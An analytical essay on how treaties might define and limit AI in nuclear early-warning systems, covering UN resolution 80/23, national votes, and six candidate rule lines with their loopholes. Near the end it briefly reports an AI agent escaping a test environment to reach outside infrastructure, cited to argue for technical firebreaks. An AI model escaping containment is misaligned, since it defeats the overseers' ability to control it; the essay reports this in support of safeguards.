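China has accepted the narrow wording on human control but not the wider wording that also covers "informing" nuclear decisions. According to GZERO Media (2024), 60 of the 100 countries at the Seoul summit backed its blueprint on military AI, and China did not. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is consistent with Beijing objecting to "informing", but the blueprint covered much else, and China may have had other reasons to stay out. The Lima wording does not cover early warning. If a classifier mistook a satellite for a missile and a president ordered a launch because of it, the launch would still comply with the Lima wording because a human made the decision.

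### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, brought the subject to the UN in October 2025. The resulting General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23, is not legally binding. Only some of its four operative paragraphs depend on how AI is defined.

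In paragraph 1 the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Because of the word "including", the demand covers every such system, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a Kalman filter is AI.

Paragraph 2, by contrast, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems "that integrate artificial intelligence" will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not define these systems, so a government that wanted to comply would have to work out which of its own are covered. The United States, for example, would have to decide whether the signature matching in its warning satellites counts. It is also somewhat unclear whom the paragraph addresses.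 In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon state" means one of the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the paragraph does not apply to them. India, which calls itself a responsible nuclear-weapon state, would find that argument harder to make.

The Assembly calls in paragraph 3 for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, again for all NC3 systems. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

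The text does not mention early warning. Its preamble expresses concern about shorter response times and identifies the decision to launch as one of the most critical stages. The text therefore leaves unclear whether "command, control and communications" includes radar, and American and Chinese uses of the term differ on that point.

The line between AI and other software did come up over one sentence of the preamble, which lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the inherent technical limitations of AI systems. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate said that the list seemed to mix general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The objection is sound, since the chip malfunction that put false missile counts on American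 screens in June 1980 did not involve AI. The Swiss delegate also thought that the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

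Four of the nuclear-armed opponents, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for votes on the text, including separate votes on two paragraphs. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the results. The paragraph that concerned Switzerland passed the Assembly by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. It received 14 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution and three more abstentions. Most of the difference came from states that did not vote on the paragraph, so the Swiss concern seems to have been a minority one. Eight states voted against paragraph 4, which only schedules a further discussion.

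### The reasons governments gave

France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers after the committee vote. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine drafts, with three sentences on this one. The three governments objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications and repeated their 2022 pledge, including the word "informing". They did not mention definitions or the automation they already use.

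The complaint about benefits has some basis, since the only opportunities the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. The three governments did not say which other benefits they had in mind, but early warning is probably one. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that American sources discuss the need to enhance warning and attack assessment, Chinese sources discuss improving strategic early warning, and Russian sources discuss swift threat detection.

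Still, the complaint can't fully explain a vote against the resolution. Australia made the same complaint but voted for it, as did Switzerland, whose delegate thought the text could have brought out how AI might help to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. These differing votes suggest that the Western nuclear powers had further reasons for voting against the resolution or felt more strongly.

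Russia is the opponent that directly raised the problem of definition. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative premature because states have no shared understanding of key concepts, "particularly the definition of artificial intelligence itself" and the related idea of human control. He argued that without agreed language, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

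Russia's argument is correct but limited, and convenient for Russia. If Russia wanted an agreed definition, it could have proposed one or supported paragraph 3, which calls for common understandings. Instead, it urged other delegations to vote against the whole text.

India abstained for several reasons. Its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, that the subject needed more deliberation because states interpret the concepts differently, and that AI might improve NC3. India also did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Drawing the line around particular uses or methods would stigmatise less than a rule on "AI".

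Mennesson and Harjani summarise China's and Pakistan's explanations of their votes. They report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states, which leaves unclear whether China shared Russia's view that the resolution came too early or the Western view that it neglected the benefits. Pakistan objected that the text did not cover risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and disclose information about them.

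Pakistan abstained, although it had named AI in NC3 as a strategic risk that could lead to miscalculation and accidents in a submission to the UN on military AI. In a separate statement, it asked how an AI-driven command system would react on detecting a high-speed missile. That question concerns warning more than launch authority, and Pakistan's main rival is only a few minutes' missile flight away.

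Israel and North Korea voted against, and Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from either.

### What the votes suggest

Analysts have gone further than the governments in explaining the votes. Mennesson and Harjani think that nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. ORF similarly says the states that voted against wanted to avoid commitments that might later constrain their strategy. An unsigned summary on fundsforNGOs News comes closest to addressing legacy automation, suggesting that after decades of partial automation, some governments may have found it hard to endorse language that asserts complete human control.

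This last idea is plausible, but it is an inference. Neither the Western governments nor Russia nor India gave existing automation as a reason. The resolution also calls for "control and oversight" rather than complete human control, and a government could easily claim to meet that standard.

There is also a simpler explanation, which is that nuclear-armed states routinely oppose nuclear resolutions that they did not write. A resolution on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which those states reject, gives a useful comparison because it won almost the same support in the same session:

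| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

The AI resolution had 36 fewer opponents and 32 more abstentions than the treaty resolution. Japan voted against the treaty resolution and abstained on the AI one, and the totals make it likely that other US allies did the same. If so, governments that normally side with the nuclear powers were less hostile to the AI resolution than to most disarmament texts, and the main obstacle would be the few governments that own the warning systems.

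On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions. France, the United Kingdom, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained, so their reservations about the nuclear text seem to be specific to NC3 rather than a general dislike of rules on military AI.

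*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against the broader resolution in 2025, after voting for a similar text in 2024, because it might lead to a global regime with central control over a critical technology. This new objection is to international rules on AI as such, so a better definition would not resolve it.

Little in 2026 suggests that Washington or Beijing has moved towards a shared text. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both stayed out of the declaration at the next summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. This was a step back for the United States, which had supported the Seoul blueprint. China presented its own concept of "human-centered" military AI. In November 2026, opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia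 weakened the outcome of talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Neither meeting was about early warning, so they are only indirect evidence of what Washington and Beijing would accept there.

### Why the line makes agreement harder

Even if the nuclear-armed states wanted a rule on AI in early warning, the choice of definition would affect whether they could agree on one.

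A ban with a broad definition would fail at once, because no government will condemn the automation it already relies on. A broad definition would be much less of an obstacle to a lighter duty. A government might accept a duty to test every automated warning component, old or new, and record the results. It could even welcome one, since American officials spent months on similar work after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

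Leaving the term undefined avoids that problem, but it would let the United States, Russia and China all promise to keep "AI" out of missile warning unless a person controls it, without changing any of their software. American officials could describe a track classifier with a handful of inputs as a statistical filter. Chinese officials could hold that a radar is not part of NC3. Russian officials could point out that there is no agreed definition of AI. All three could sign in good faith, or something close to it.

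Even a vague pledge has some value. Biden and Xi could agree in Lima partly because they did not have to settle definitions, and other governments can now quote the sentence they produced. An official who wants to hand more of the warning process to software now has to explain how that fits the pledge. But a vague text may also satisfy the demand for a rule and so reduce the pressure for a precise one.

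#### Who would pay for the rule

A rule that exempted existing systems and banned new learned components would also favor the United States and Russia, which could keep the warning software they have written by hand over decades. A country still building its warning system would have to write its detection rules from scratch, with far fewer recorded launches to guide its engineers. China and India would have good reason to see this as unfair. The NPT similarly uses a cut-off date to separate five permitted nuclear powers from everyone else, and in the same UN debate Pakistan's delegate called that treaty "inherently unequal and discriminatory".

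A rule that allowed learned components but required a classical detector alongside each one would favour the same two countries, because they already have classical detectors. Their advantage would remain even if states allowed machine learning freely. The United States has made infrared recordings of launches since the 1970s, so it has better training data than a newcomer.

ORF's analysts see little sign that India will automate its NC3 soon, given how firmly its political leaders control nuclear weapons. A ban would therefore change almost nothing for India today. But the same analysts argue that India cannot risk rigid doctrine while its rivals adopt AI, so a ban would rule out options it might want in ten years. Governments tend to be reluctant to give up options whose value they can't yet estimate.

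#### Promises that nobody can check

Other governments could check a ban on learned components only if the owner opened its developers' records, and China's position on disclosure makes that unlikely. In the committee debate, its delegate opposed uniform standards of nuclear transparency and wanted each country to take voluntary measures suited to its own conditions. He was discussing a different resolution, but training data and version histories for warning software are surely more sensitive than the doctrines and reports at issue there.

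The usual conclusion that states will reject limits they cannot verify, for fear that a rival might cheat and gain an advantage, applies less well to early warning than it did to missile defence. If Russia secretly installed a classifier that produced fewer false alarms without missing real attacks, Americans would be safer, since a false alarm in Moscow endangers them too. The danger is a classifier that is worse than its owners believe. A government would therefore care more about whether its rival had tested the software properly than about whether it had broken a ban on machine learning. This suggests exchanges on test methods, which states could hold without revealing the code.

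ORF describes the American, Chinese and Russian discussion of AI in NC3 as leaning towards competitive advantage and stronger deterrence. A country that plans to launch before incoming missiles land might regard faster warning as a military gain, and would then worry about rivals cheating on any limits. States that had given up launching on warning would have less reason to compete over software speed.

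### A rule that never mentions AI

Many of these difficulties come from the word "AI", so one response is to leave it out. People fear that machines will take over nuclear decisions, and a rule can forbid that whatever technology the machines use. Paragraph 1 of the resolution already takes this approach. It applies equally to a neural network and to the hand-written software at Thule in 1960. A contractor cannot escape it by renaming a product, and it will not go out of date when methods change. Governments also reached consensus on the 2026 description of autonomous weapons, which does not use the term "AI".

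The reply is a serious one, but it depends on what "human control" means, and supporters of the resolution already disagree about that. Australia's delegate took it to concern "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". Zimbabwe's delegate wanted nuclear weapons under "total and uncompromised human control". Mennesson and Harjani list the definition of control and what qualifies as oversight among the issues still to settle. Russia said that neither human control nor AI has an agreed meaning. Applying the phrase to an actual warning system gives at least three quite different rules.

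The easiest standard to agree on is that a person decides on the launch, and China and the United States have effectively agreed to it. It places no limits on early warning. Every publicly known warning system in service would meet this standard, and so would one that used neural networks at every step from the satellite to the president's screen.

One reading would require a person to judge every alert before it goes to national leaders. This has some merit. In accounts of the American system from the 1980s, crews and the NORAD commander did this, so the rule would write existing practice into an agreement. It would forbid a direct link from automatic alerts to the president or to software that prepares a response. The Defense Innovation Unit's "synthesis engine" would have to keep its automated workflows out of nuclear warning. The rule would also restrict purely classical software, as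 it should.

The workload would put pressure on such a rule. Suppose that satellites see 300 launches in a day during a regional war and that a crew spends three minutes judging each one. That would take 15 hours, and 480 launches would take one crew all 24. Commanders would then want software to dismiss the obvious cases and leave only the rest to a person. A government could still claim to comply, because a person had judged every alert the software raised.

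**A person controls every step that affects the warning.** This is the literal meaning of control over "all actions critical to informing" a decision, if detection counts as critical. The rule is impossible to follow with a radar that tests a million cells a second, because an operator checking one cell a second would need more than 11 days to get through one second of data. The rule would prohibit every warning radar since 1961, as would a ban on AI that defined AI very broadly.

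The technology-neutral reply therefore replaces the problem of defining "AI" with the problem of defining "control". It is still worthwhile, because the middle reading gives a rule that states could sign without first agreeing whether logistic regression is AI. Drafters could add other technology-neutral requirements. For example, crews would have to see the satellite and radar reports separately, and no program could merge them into a single verdict before a person had looked at both. Officers used that separation to recognize that the attack warning of November 1979 was false.

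None of these requirements covers the case where a filter discards a real launch, because then there is no alert for a person to judge. To reduce that risk, someone has to examine how the filter behaves in conditions missing from its developers' data before it goes into service. An engineer can do much of that on paper for a hand-written rule, but not for a fitted classifier. A requirement that didn't distinguish between them could call for "adequate testing" of both, but its drafters would have to treat the two kinds of software differently once they defined "adequate".

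## Six possible lines tested on the same components

It is easier to judge a rule on warning software against particular components than in the abstract. These seven run from the radar receiver to the commander's screen:

| Component | What it does | Nearest known example |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR threshold | Compares each radar cell with the average of its neighbours | Standard radar method since 1968 |
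| Tracker | Joins detections into a path with a Kalman filter and predicts the impact point | US radars have predicted impacts since 1961 |
| Infrared templates | Match a rocket's heat signature with stored signatures | US warning satellites by 1980 |
| Tuned detector | Works like the CFAR threshold, but a learning program chose its settings from recordings | None public |
| Track filter | Removes tracks that a trained classifier considers false | Northrop Grumman's software, in development in 2024 |
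| Fusion engine | Combines data from many sensors into alerts with a confidence score | The Defense Innovation Unit's request of 2026 |
| Summariser | A language model that condenses warning messages for a commander | None public in early warning |

Six possible lines can then be applied to each component:

1. **Technique.** The rule covers any component whose decision rule a program fitted to data.
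2. **Date.** It covers whatever was not in service on a cut-off date, here 1 January 2027.
3. **Stage.** It covers classification and attack assessment and leaves detection and tracking free.
4. **Properties.** It exempts a component if its decision rule stays fixed in operation, the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can derive its error rate from a stated model. It covers everything else.
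5. **Independence.** A learned component may run beside a path that has no learned parts but may not replace it.
6. **Role.** The rule covers everything critical to informing a decision on nuclear use.

Governments have adopted wording close to the role line, and analysts have proposed rules close to the technique and independence lines. The date, stage and properties lines were drawn up for this comparison, though each is based partly on published ideas.

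The table assumes that the track filter, the fusion engine and the summariser do not enter service before the cut-off.

| Component | Technique | Date | Stage | Properties | Independence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR threshold | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tracker | No | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes |
| Infrared templates | Disputed | No | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Yes |
| Tuned detector | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
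| Track filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summariser | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six lines cover the track filter and the fusion engine, so the choice between them mostly affects the other five components. It also affects what a rule can require. The role line, for example, could not be used for a ban because it covers all the automation that governments already rely on.

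The infrared templates are the hardest case. Nobody has said publicly whether engineers wrote them or a program fitted them, so it is unclear whether the technique and independence lines cover them. The stage line does, because the templates perform classification. The properties line probably does too, because an engineer can calculate how often noise would distort a known signature beyond recognition, but not how often an unfamiliar missile or a natural event would resemble one.

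### Drawing the line by technique

In a 2023 commentary, Saltini called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable. She treated the rule-based software already in those systems as a different kind of AI. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she argued for a "firm line" between rule-based AI, basic machine learning and deep learning, because their risks differ.

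The technique line and her moratorium differ on her middle category. The tuned detector and a track filter with a few inputs would probably count as basic machine learning, so a moratorium on neural networks would not cover them, but the technique line does. The technique line also closes a loophole in the moratorium that would let a contractor replace a neural network with several thousand decision trees, which sort inputs through yes-or-no questions and can be just as hard to follow.

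The best argument for the technique line is that it matches a real engineering difference. Developers know whether they fitted a rule, and it is usually harder to repair a fitted rule or derive its error rates. But the difference in reliability is less clear. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that both kinds of software can fail abruptly in unforeseen situations, and that machine learning with enough data typically handles many more conditions. Saltini herself writes that rule-based systems perform poorly in unpredictable scenarios, which would surely include a nuclear attack.

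In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US official Chris McGuire calls the idea of "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. He would limit AI only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. His argument is strongest against a ban on all fitted rules, which would remove the tuned detector along with the fusion engine.

Offline tuning is the easiest way around the technique line. A developer could train a network to reject false tracks, study its decisions and write 30 if-then conditions that reproduce most of them. The finished software would contain only readable rules. Drafters could extend the line to cover rules copied from a trained model, but a contractor could then ask a language model to write the conditions. No program would have fitted those rules to recorded launches, and no engineer would have derived them.

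Another state could check very little of this. Saltini cites the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 as a precedent for a moratorium. That halt led to more work with computer simulations and later to US support for a test ban treaty. But seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, and there is no comparable way to detect a small training run.

### Drawing the line by date

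A cut-off date removes the need to define machine learning. The infrared templates stay, whoever made them, and anything new needs approval. Saltini's moratorium would have a similar effect for neural networks, stopping new integration while leaving existing systems in place.

A cut-off in the next few years might also be well timed, because it could come before most of the components it is meant to restrict. A follow-up interview for War on the Rocks, two years after a 2024 article on the subject, described AI in US nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" to other concerns, although work had not stopped. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

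A date line has the drawback of protecting bad software and blocking good repairs. If governments had frozen warning software on 1 October 1960, the radar at Thule would have kept the rule that wrongly classified the moon as a missile four days later, and the filter that fixed it would have needed special permission. Any workable date line must let engineers correct faults, and that exception makes the line easy to evade.

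Suppose a treaty counts an update as a new system if it replaces more than 10% of the code. Ten updates of 9% each, all to different parts, would replace 90% of the code, and none would count as a new system. Drafters can prevent this by comparing each version with the one in service on the cut-off date, instead of with the previous version. Even then, the percentage of code replaced is a poor measure of a change's importance, because the weights of a small network might make up a tiny fraction of a warning system's code and still determine which tracks the crew sees.

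The date line allows more checking than the technique line. On the cut-off date, each government could give the others a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters computed from the code. The string doesn't reveal the code, but any change to the code produces a different string. Inspectors who later saw the software could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the old version. They would still need access to the computers that run the warning system, and every legitimate repair would require a new fingerprint and an explanation.

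### Drawing the line by stage

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together over 60 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation's summary of the meeting, recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk of any use of AI. It puts early warning as a whole under "situation monitoring", one of eight areas where militaries might use AI. Hruby and Miller divide early warning into detection, warning and attack characterisation, but do not exempt any of these tasks. The stage line exempts detection and tracking.

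The argument for this rule is that it concentrates on the part that is hardest to test. Developers can test a learned detector on recorded launches, but they have no recorded attack on which to test software that assesses one.

But the stages are not as separate as the argument requires. The tracker's impact prediction indicates the attacker's target, which is part of attack assessment, so a strict reader could put software from 1961 on the wrong side of the line. Hypersonic gliders make the problem worse because they steer through the upper atmosphere instead of coasting. Hruby and Miller describe how a system trained on possible missile types and their flight characteristics might match a glider's movements to probable high-value targets. Developers would have to train it partly on simulated flights because so few real ones exist. A contractor could call this "tracking", even though the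 software would be predicting what the attacker intends to hit.

The track filter is even easier to relabel. Under Strategic Command's broad use of "detection", much of its work would fall in the free zone. The Federation of American Scientists' report lists "anomaly detection" among the lower-risk uses that governments should try first, and a contractor could apply that term to a filter that discards odd-looking tracks. The summariser might also escape restriction, since its maker could say that it only shortens text. Yet a summary that left out "radar has not confirmed" could completely change the commander's assessment.

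To check a stage line, another state would need to see what passes between the stages. Two governments could agree on a set of simulated tracks, run them through a copy of the software and count how many reach the crew. If a component that supposedly only tracks objects received 1,000 tracks and passed on 940, its owner would have to explain the missing 60. This would reveal hidden filtering without exposing the code, but only in the copy that the owner chose to show.

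### Drawing the line by properties

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the attributes of AI systems that they consider destabilising. A properties line instead lists the attributes that make software acceptable. One candidate is determinism, which Mishra and Reiner define as always producing the same output from the same input. They count rule-based and expert systems as deterministic.

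Civil nuclear power has a similar distinction. A reactor cybersecurity paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission contrasts existing automatic controls, which act on fixed setpoints, parameters or scripts, with highly autonomous control. A valve that shuts at a set pressure clearly belongs to the first group. The CFAR threshold is harder to classify because it changes with every cell, so the properties line has to require a fixed rule, not a fixed threshold.

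A rule requiring fixed and reproducible software would exclude little, because a neural network with frozen weights can give the same output every time it receives the same input. Of the seven components, only the summariser would usually fail, because language models tend to choose words partly at random, and its developers could turn that randomness off. The line between legacy automation and machine learning depends almost entirely on whether engineers can derive a component's error rate.

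The tuned detector passes that test. If a learning program selects a multiplier of 18 for use with 16 neighbours, an engineer can put those numbers into the usual formula, (1 + 18/16)^(-16), and find a false alarm rate of about 5.8 in a million under the standard noise model. The calculation is the same however the 18 was chosen. The properties line therefore gives a more sensible answer here than the technique line, which treats this one number like the fusion engine's weights. A track filter might pass too, if its developers chose a design like the nearest-neighbour radar detector, whose inventors could derive its false alarm rate. This would give contractors a reason to prefer such designs.

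The weak point is the phrase "stated model", since a developer can choose a convenient model. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless events seem to follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the alert threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average. The calculated false alarm rate is one in a million. If the scores really follow a curve with the same spread but fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), the true rate is about one in 1,200. The two curves look much alike except at the extremes. Drafters could require a model of the physical signal instead of the software's own scores, which would close this loophole but also exclude some honest designs.

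A contractor could also retrain the software every night and load the new version each morning. The rule would stay fixed during each day's operation, so a definition that relies on the word "fixed" needs to set a minimum period or require a review of every version.

A crew could demonstrate some of these properties to foreign observers, for example by replaying the same recording twice and getting the same result. Showing the real multiplier would be riskier, because it would help an attacker estimate how faint a launch must be to go undetected.

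### Keeping a second path

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) comes close to the independence line. Higgins wants early warning to keep working if the AI fails, and wants leaders always to be able to check the AI's conclusions against independent sources. Saltini's 2025 brief also recommends redundant systems alongside AI, because an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

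The independence line requires both paths to run all the time. A backup that crews switch on after a breakdown would satisfy the first of Higgins's conditions, but a classifier that mistakes a missile for a satellite has not broken down, so nobody would switch the backup on. Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would reduce shared errors, but the extra algorithms would not count as a second path here because all of them are learned.

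Under this line, a learned component may add alerts but may not cancel any. In the earlier example, the written rule raises ten false alarms a year from 10,000 harmless events, and the learned classifier raises two. Suppose also that each misses 10% of real launches and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Real launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule alone | 10 a year | 10% |
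| Learned classifier alone | 2 a year | 10% |
| Alert if either reports a missile | about 12 a year | 1% |
| Alert only if both report a missile | 1 in 500 years | 19% |

The independence line permits only the third arrangement, in which either path can raise an alert. This protects well against missed launches but gives up the main benefit of a learned filter, fewer false alarms. The track filter as described deletes whatever it rejects, which is the fourth arrangement. To meet this line, its developers would have to make it mark doubtful tracks and leave them on the screen. The figure of one in 500 years is far too optimistic in any case, since difficult events would probably fool both paths.

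Like the technique line, the independence line needs a definition of "learned", but mistakes in that definition do much less harm. If drafters wrongly classify the tuned detector as learned under a ban, the radar loses the detector. Under the independence line, the same mistake only requires the radar to run the old settings beside the new ones, which takes one extra comparison per cell.

An owner could comply in name only in two fairly easy ways. The first is to let the classical path decay. If engineers raised the CFAR multiplier far enough, the radar would still have a path without learned parts, but that path would miss many real echoes. The second is to let the learned path report first. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which satellites detect a launch from a site where other sensors had already seen preparations. A warning could then go out before a second type of sensor had confirmed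 the launch, to give leaders as much time as possible. The classical confirmation would still arrive, but perhaps after they had made up their minds. A strict version of the line would hold back the learned alert until the classical path had reported, and some governments would not accept that delay.

This line is probably the easiest of the six to demonstrate. A government could switch off the learned components in a test facility and show that the rest of the system still reports a simulated launch, or even a real missile test that the other side had announced in advance. Such openness has a modest precedent. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs to watch missile warning data, because both governments feared that the date change would disrupt their computers.

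### Covering whatever informs the decision

The 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States comes close to the role line with its phrase "critical to informing". US Strategic Command repeated the wording in its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote. In the same passage, the command promises to use machine learning to "enable and accelerate" human decisions.

The role line's best feature is that it has the widest reach. Saltini notes that AI outside the nuclear command system, for instance in an intelligence platform, can still influence a nuclear decision. The other five lines, if applied only to warning systems, could miss a language model outside the warning network that wrongly reported a nuclear weapon on a ship. The role line would cover that model as soon as its report went to someone deciding on nuclear use.

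Because there is no agreed list of critical actions, governments can interpret "critical" narrowly. If a warning centre has two paths, its owner can argue that neither is critical because the other would still work. A government that carefully followed the independence line could therefore declare most of its software outside the role line.

A line that requires human control over each covered action also conflicts with Russian practice. According to Hruby and Miller, the Russian system sends an automatic warning directly to the leadership, while a duty officer reports separately and can argue for blocking it. Some American commanders have wanted to move in the same direction. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told Congress that people should supervise nuclear missile detection instead of approving each step, because machines are faster.

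The Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other participants adopted at a meeting in July 2026, instead calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, as the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) reports. But every government would say that its own integration was careful. The commentary is more concrete, saying that decision-makers should at least know when AI generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it, though time is the hardest of these to provide.

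Other governments could compare lists of the functions that each considers critical, but could not tell whether a list was complete. The European Leadership Network (2024) proposed a self-assessment that might help. The questions cover which vulnerability tests a state conducts on its NC3 systems and how, and the Network recommends fail-safe reviews that include warning and attack assessment. A government could answer much of this without showing its code, but nobody could verify the answers.

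### One small upgrade at a time

Most of these evasions involve a single change of label or design. A slower route may be more likely in practice, because nobody needs to intend it. Imagine that an air force improves its track filter over several years:

1. The filter marks doubtful tracks on the screen and deletes none.
2. Crews find the marked tracks distracting, so the screen hides them unless an operator asks for them.
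3. Operators rarely ask, so the filter deletes the marked tracks.
4. A fusion engine merges the remaining tracks with satellite data and shows one score.

Each change is small and has a sensible reason. By the end, the crew can no longer notice a discarded launch and no longer has the kind of separate reports that exposed the false attack of November 1979.

A ban based on technique, stage or properties would stop the first step, which does the least harm and might help the crew. The date line would also stop it if any new component counted, whatever its size. If the date line depended only on the percentage of changed code, it might stop none of the four steps. The role line already covers the old software, so its coverage does not change as the danger grows. The independence line allows the first step and clearly forbids the third. The second step is harder to judge because the track still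 exists but nobody sees it. Drafters could settle this by requiring the classical path's output to appear on the crew's screen without a request.

The Federation of American Scientists' report calls this kind of drift "function creep". It recommends "firebreaks", so that a tool introduced for support cannot move towards decision functions without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. The summariser could easily drift in this way. A command might introduce a language model to condense maintenance logs, then extend the same software to weather reports, and then to warning messages. The European Leadership Network's 2026 commentary uses "firebreaks" to mean technical barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their authorised role. It cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident did not involve nuclear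 systems, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's instructions as the barrier.

A firebreak still needs a trigger, and "new function" is a better one than "new software", because an air force can change a component's function without changing its code. For example, if officers began to use the filter's score to decide whether to wake the president, the filter would immediately have a new function.

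### Combining the lines

Saltini's 2025 brief already suggests a combination. She would set thresholds by the technology, its place in or near NC3, and the degree of human control and redundancy. In her example, an opaque vision model in early warning is very risky without verification and backup, but the same kind of model could be beneficial if it ran redundantly and developers had largely dealt with its errors and security flaws. This is sensible, but she does not say how to weigh the three factors, and governments would probably score their own systems leniently.

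Simpler pairs are easier to test on the seven components:

| Combination | Clearly covers | Disputed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage and technique: learned parts in classification or attack assessment | Track filter, fusion engine | Infrared templates, summariser | Learned detection and tracking stay free |
| Technique and properties: learned parts without a derivable error rate | Track filter, fusion engine, summariser | Infrared templates | Developers can state a convenient model |
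| Independence and a declared list of functions | Tuned detector, track filter, fusion engine, summariser | Infrared templates | False alarms stay, and owners maintain two paths |
| Role and a duty to test | All seven | None | Outsiders cannot judge the tests |

The first three combinations avoid both extremes. All cover the fusion engine, and none clearly covers the CFAR threshold or the tracker. The fourth covers everything, which is tolerable only because the duty is light. The Federation of American Scientists' report lists things the tests might cover, including false alarms, deliberate manipulation, changes in performance over time, and how crews and software perform together. Such tests would be useful for old software too.

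**Stage with technique** is the simplest basis for a ban. It would keep learned software out of the steps where developers have the least evidence, and it would let the United States and Russia keep nearly everything they have. But it would still allow a learned detector, which could miss faint launches, and a contractor could move the track filter into the "detection" stage. The drafters would have to define the stages by what the software does, for example by treating any component that removes a track as a classifier.

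**Technique with properties** would exempt the tuned detector and favour designs that engineers can analyse. It suits a review board with access to the code, such as the office that controls changes to the American warning system. It suits a treaty much less, because other governments would have to trust each owner's mathematics.

Under the third combination, **independence with a declared list**, each government would publish the functions it promises to keep running without learned parts. The list might contain reporting a launch, identifying the object, predicting where a ballistic missile will land, and showing the satellite and radar reports separately. Naming the functions also avoids the dispute over whether NC3 includes radars. The CFAR threshold and the tracker would stay as they are. The tuned detector would run beside its old settings, the track filter would mark tracks instead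 of deleting them, and the fusion engine would leave the separate reports on the screen. The summariser's output would appear next to a plain display of impact areas and minutes remaining, which NORAD has had in some form since the early 1960s.

Adding a date would settle how to classify the infrared templates, because whatever was in service on the cut-off date could count as the path without learned parts. Countries that are still building their warning systems would need a different starting point, such as the first classical path they declare. Otherwise the rule would give the United States or Russia a legal advantage for having built its system earlier.

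This third option seems the most promising, mainly because mistakes in drafting it would do little harm and a government could demonstrate compliance without showing its code. However, crews would still see every false alarm the written rules produce and would have to learn two systems. A government could also publish a very short list, although other governments would at least see what was missing.

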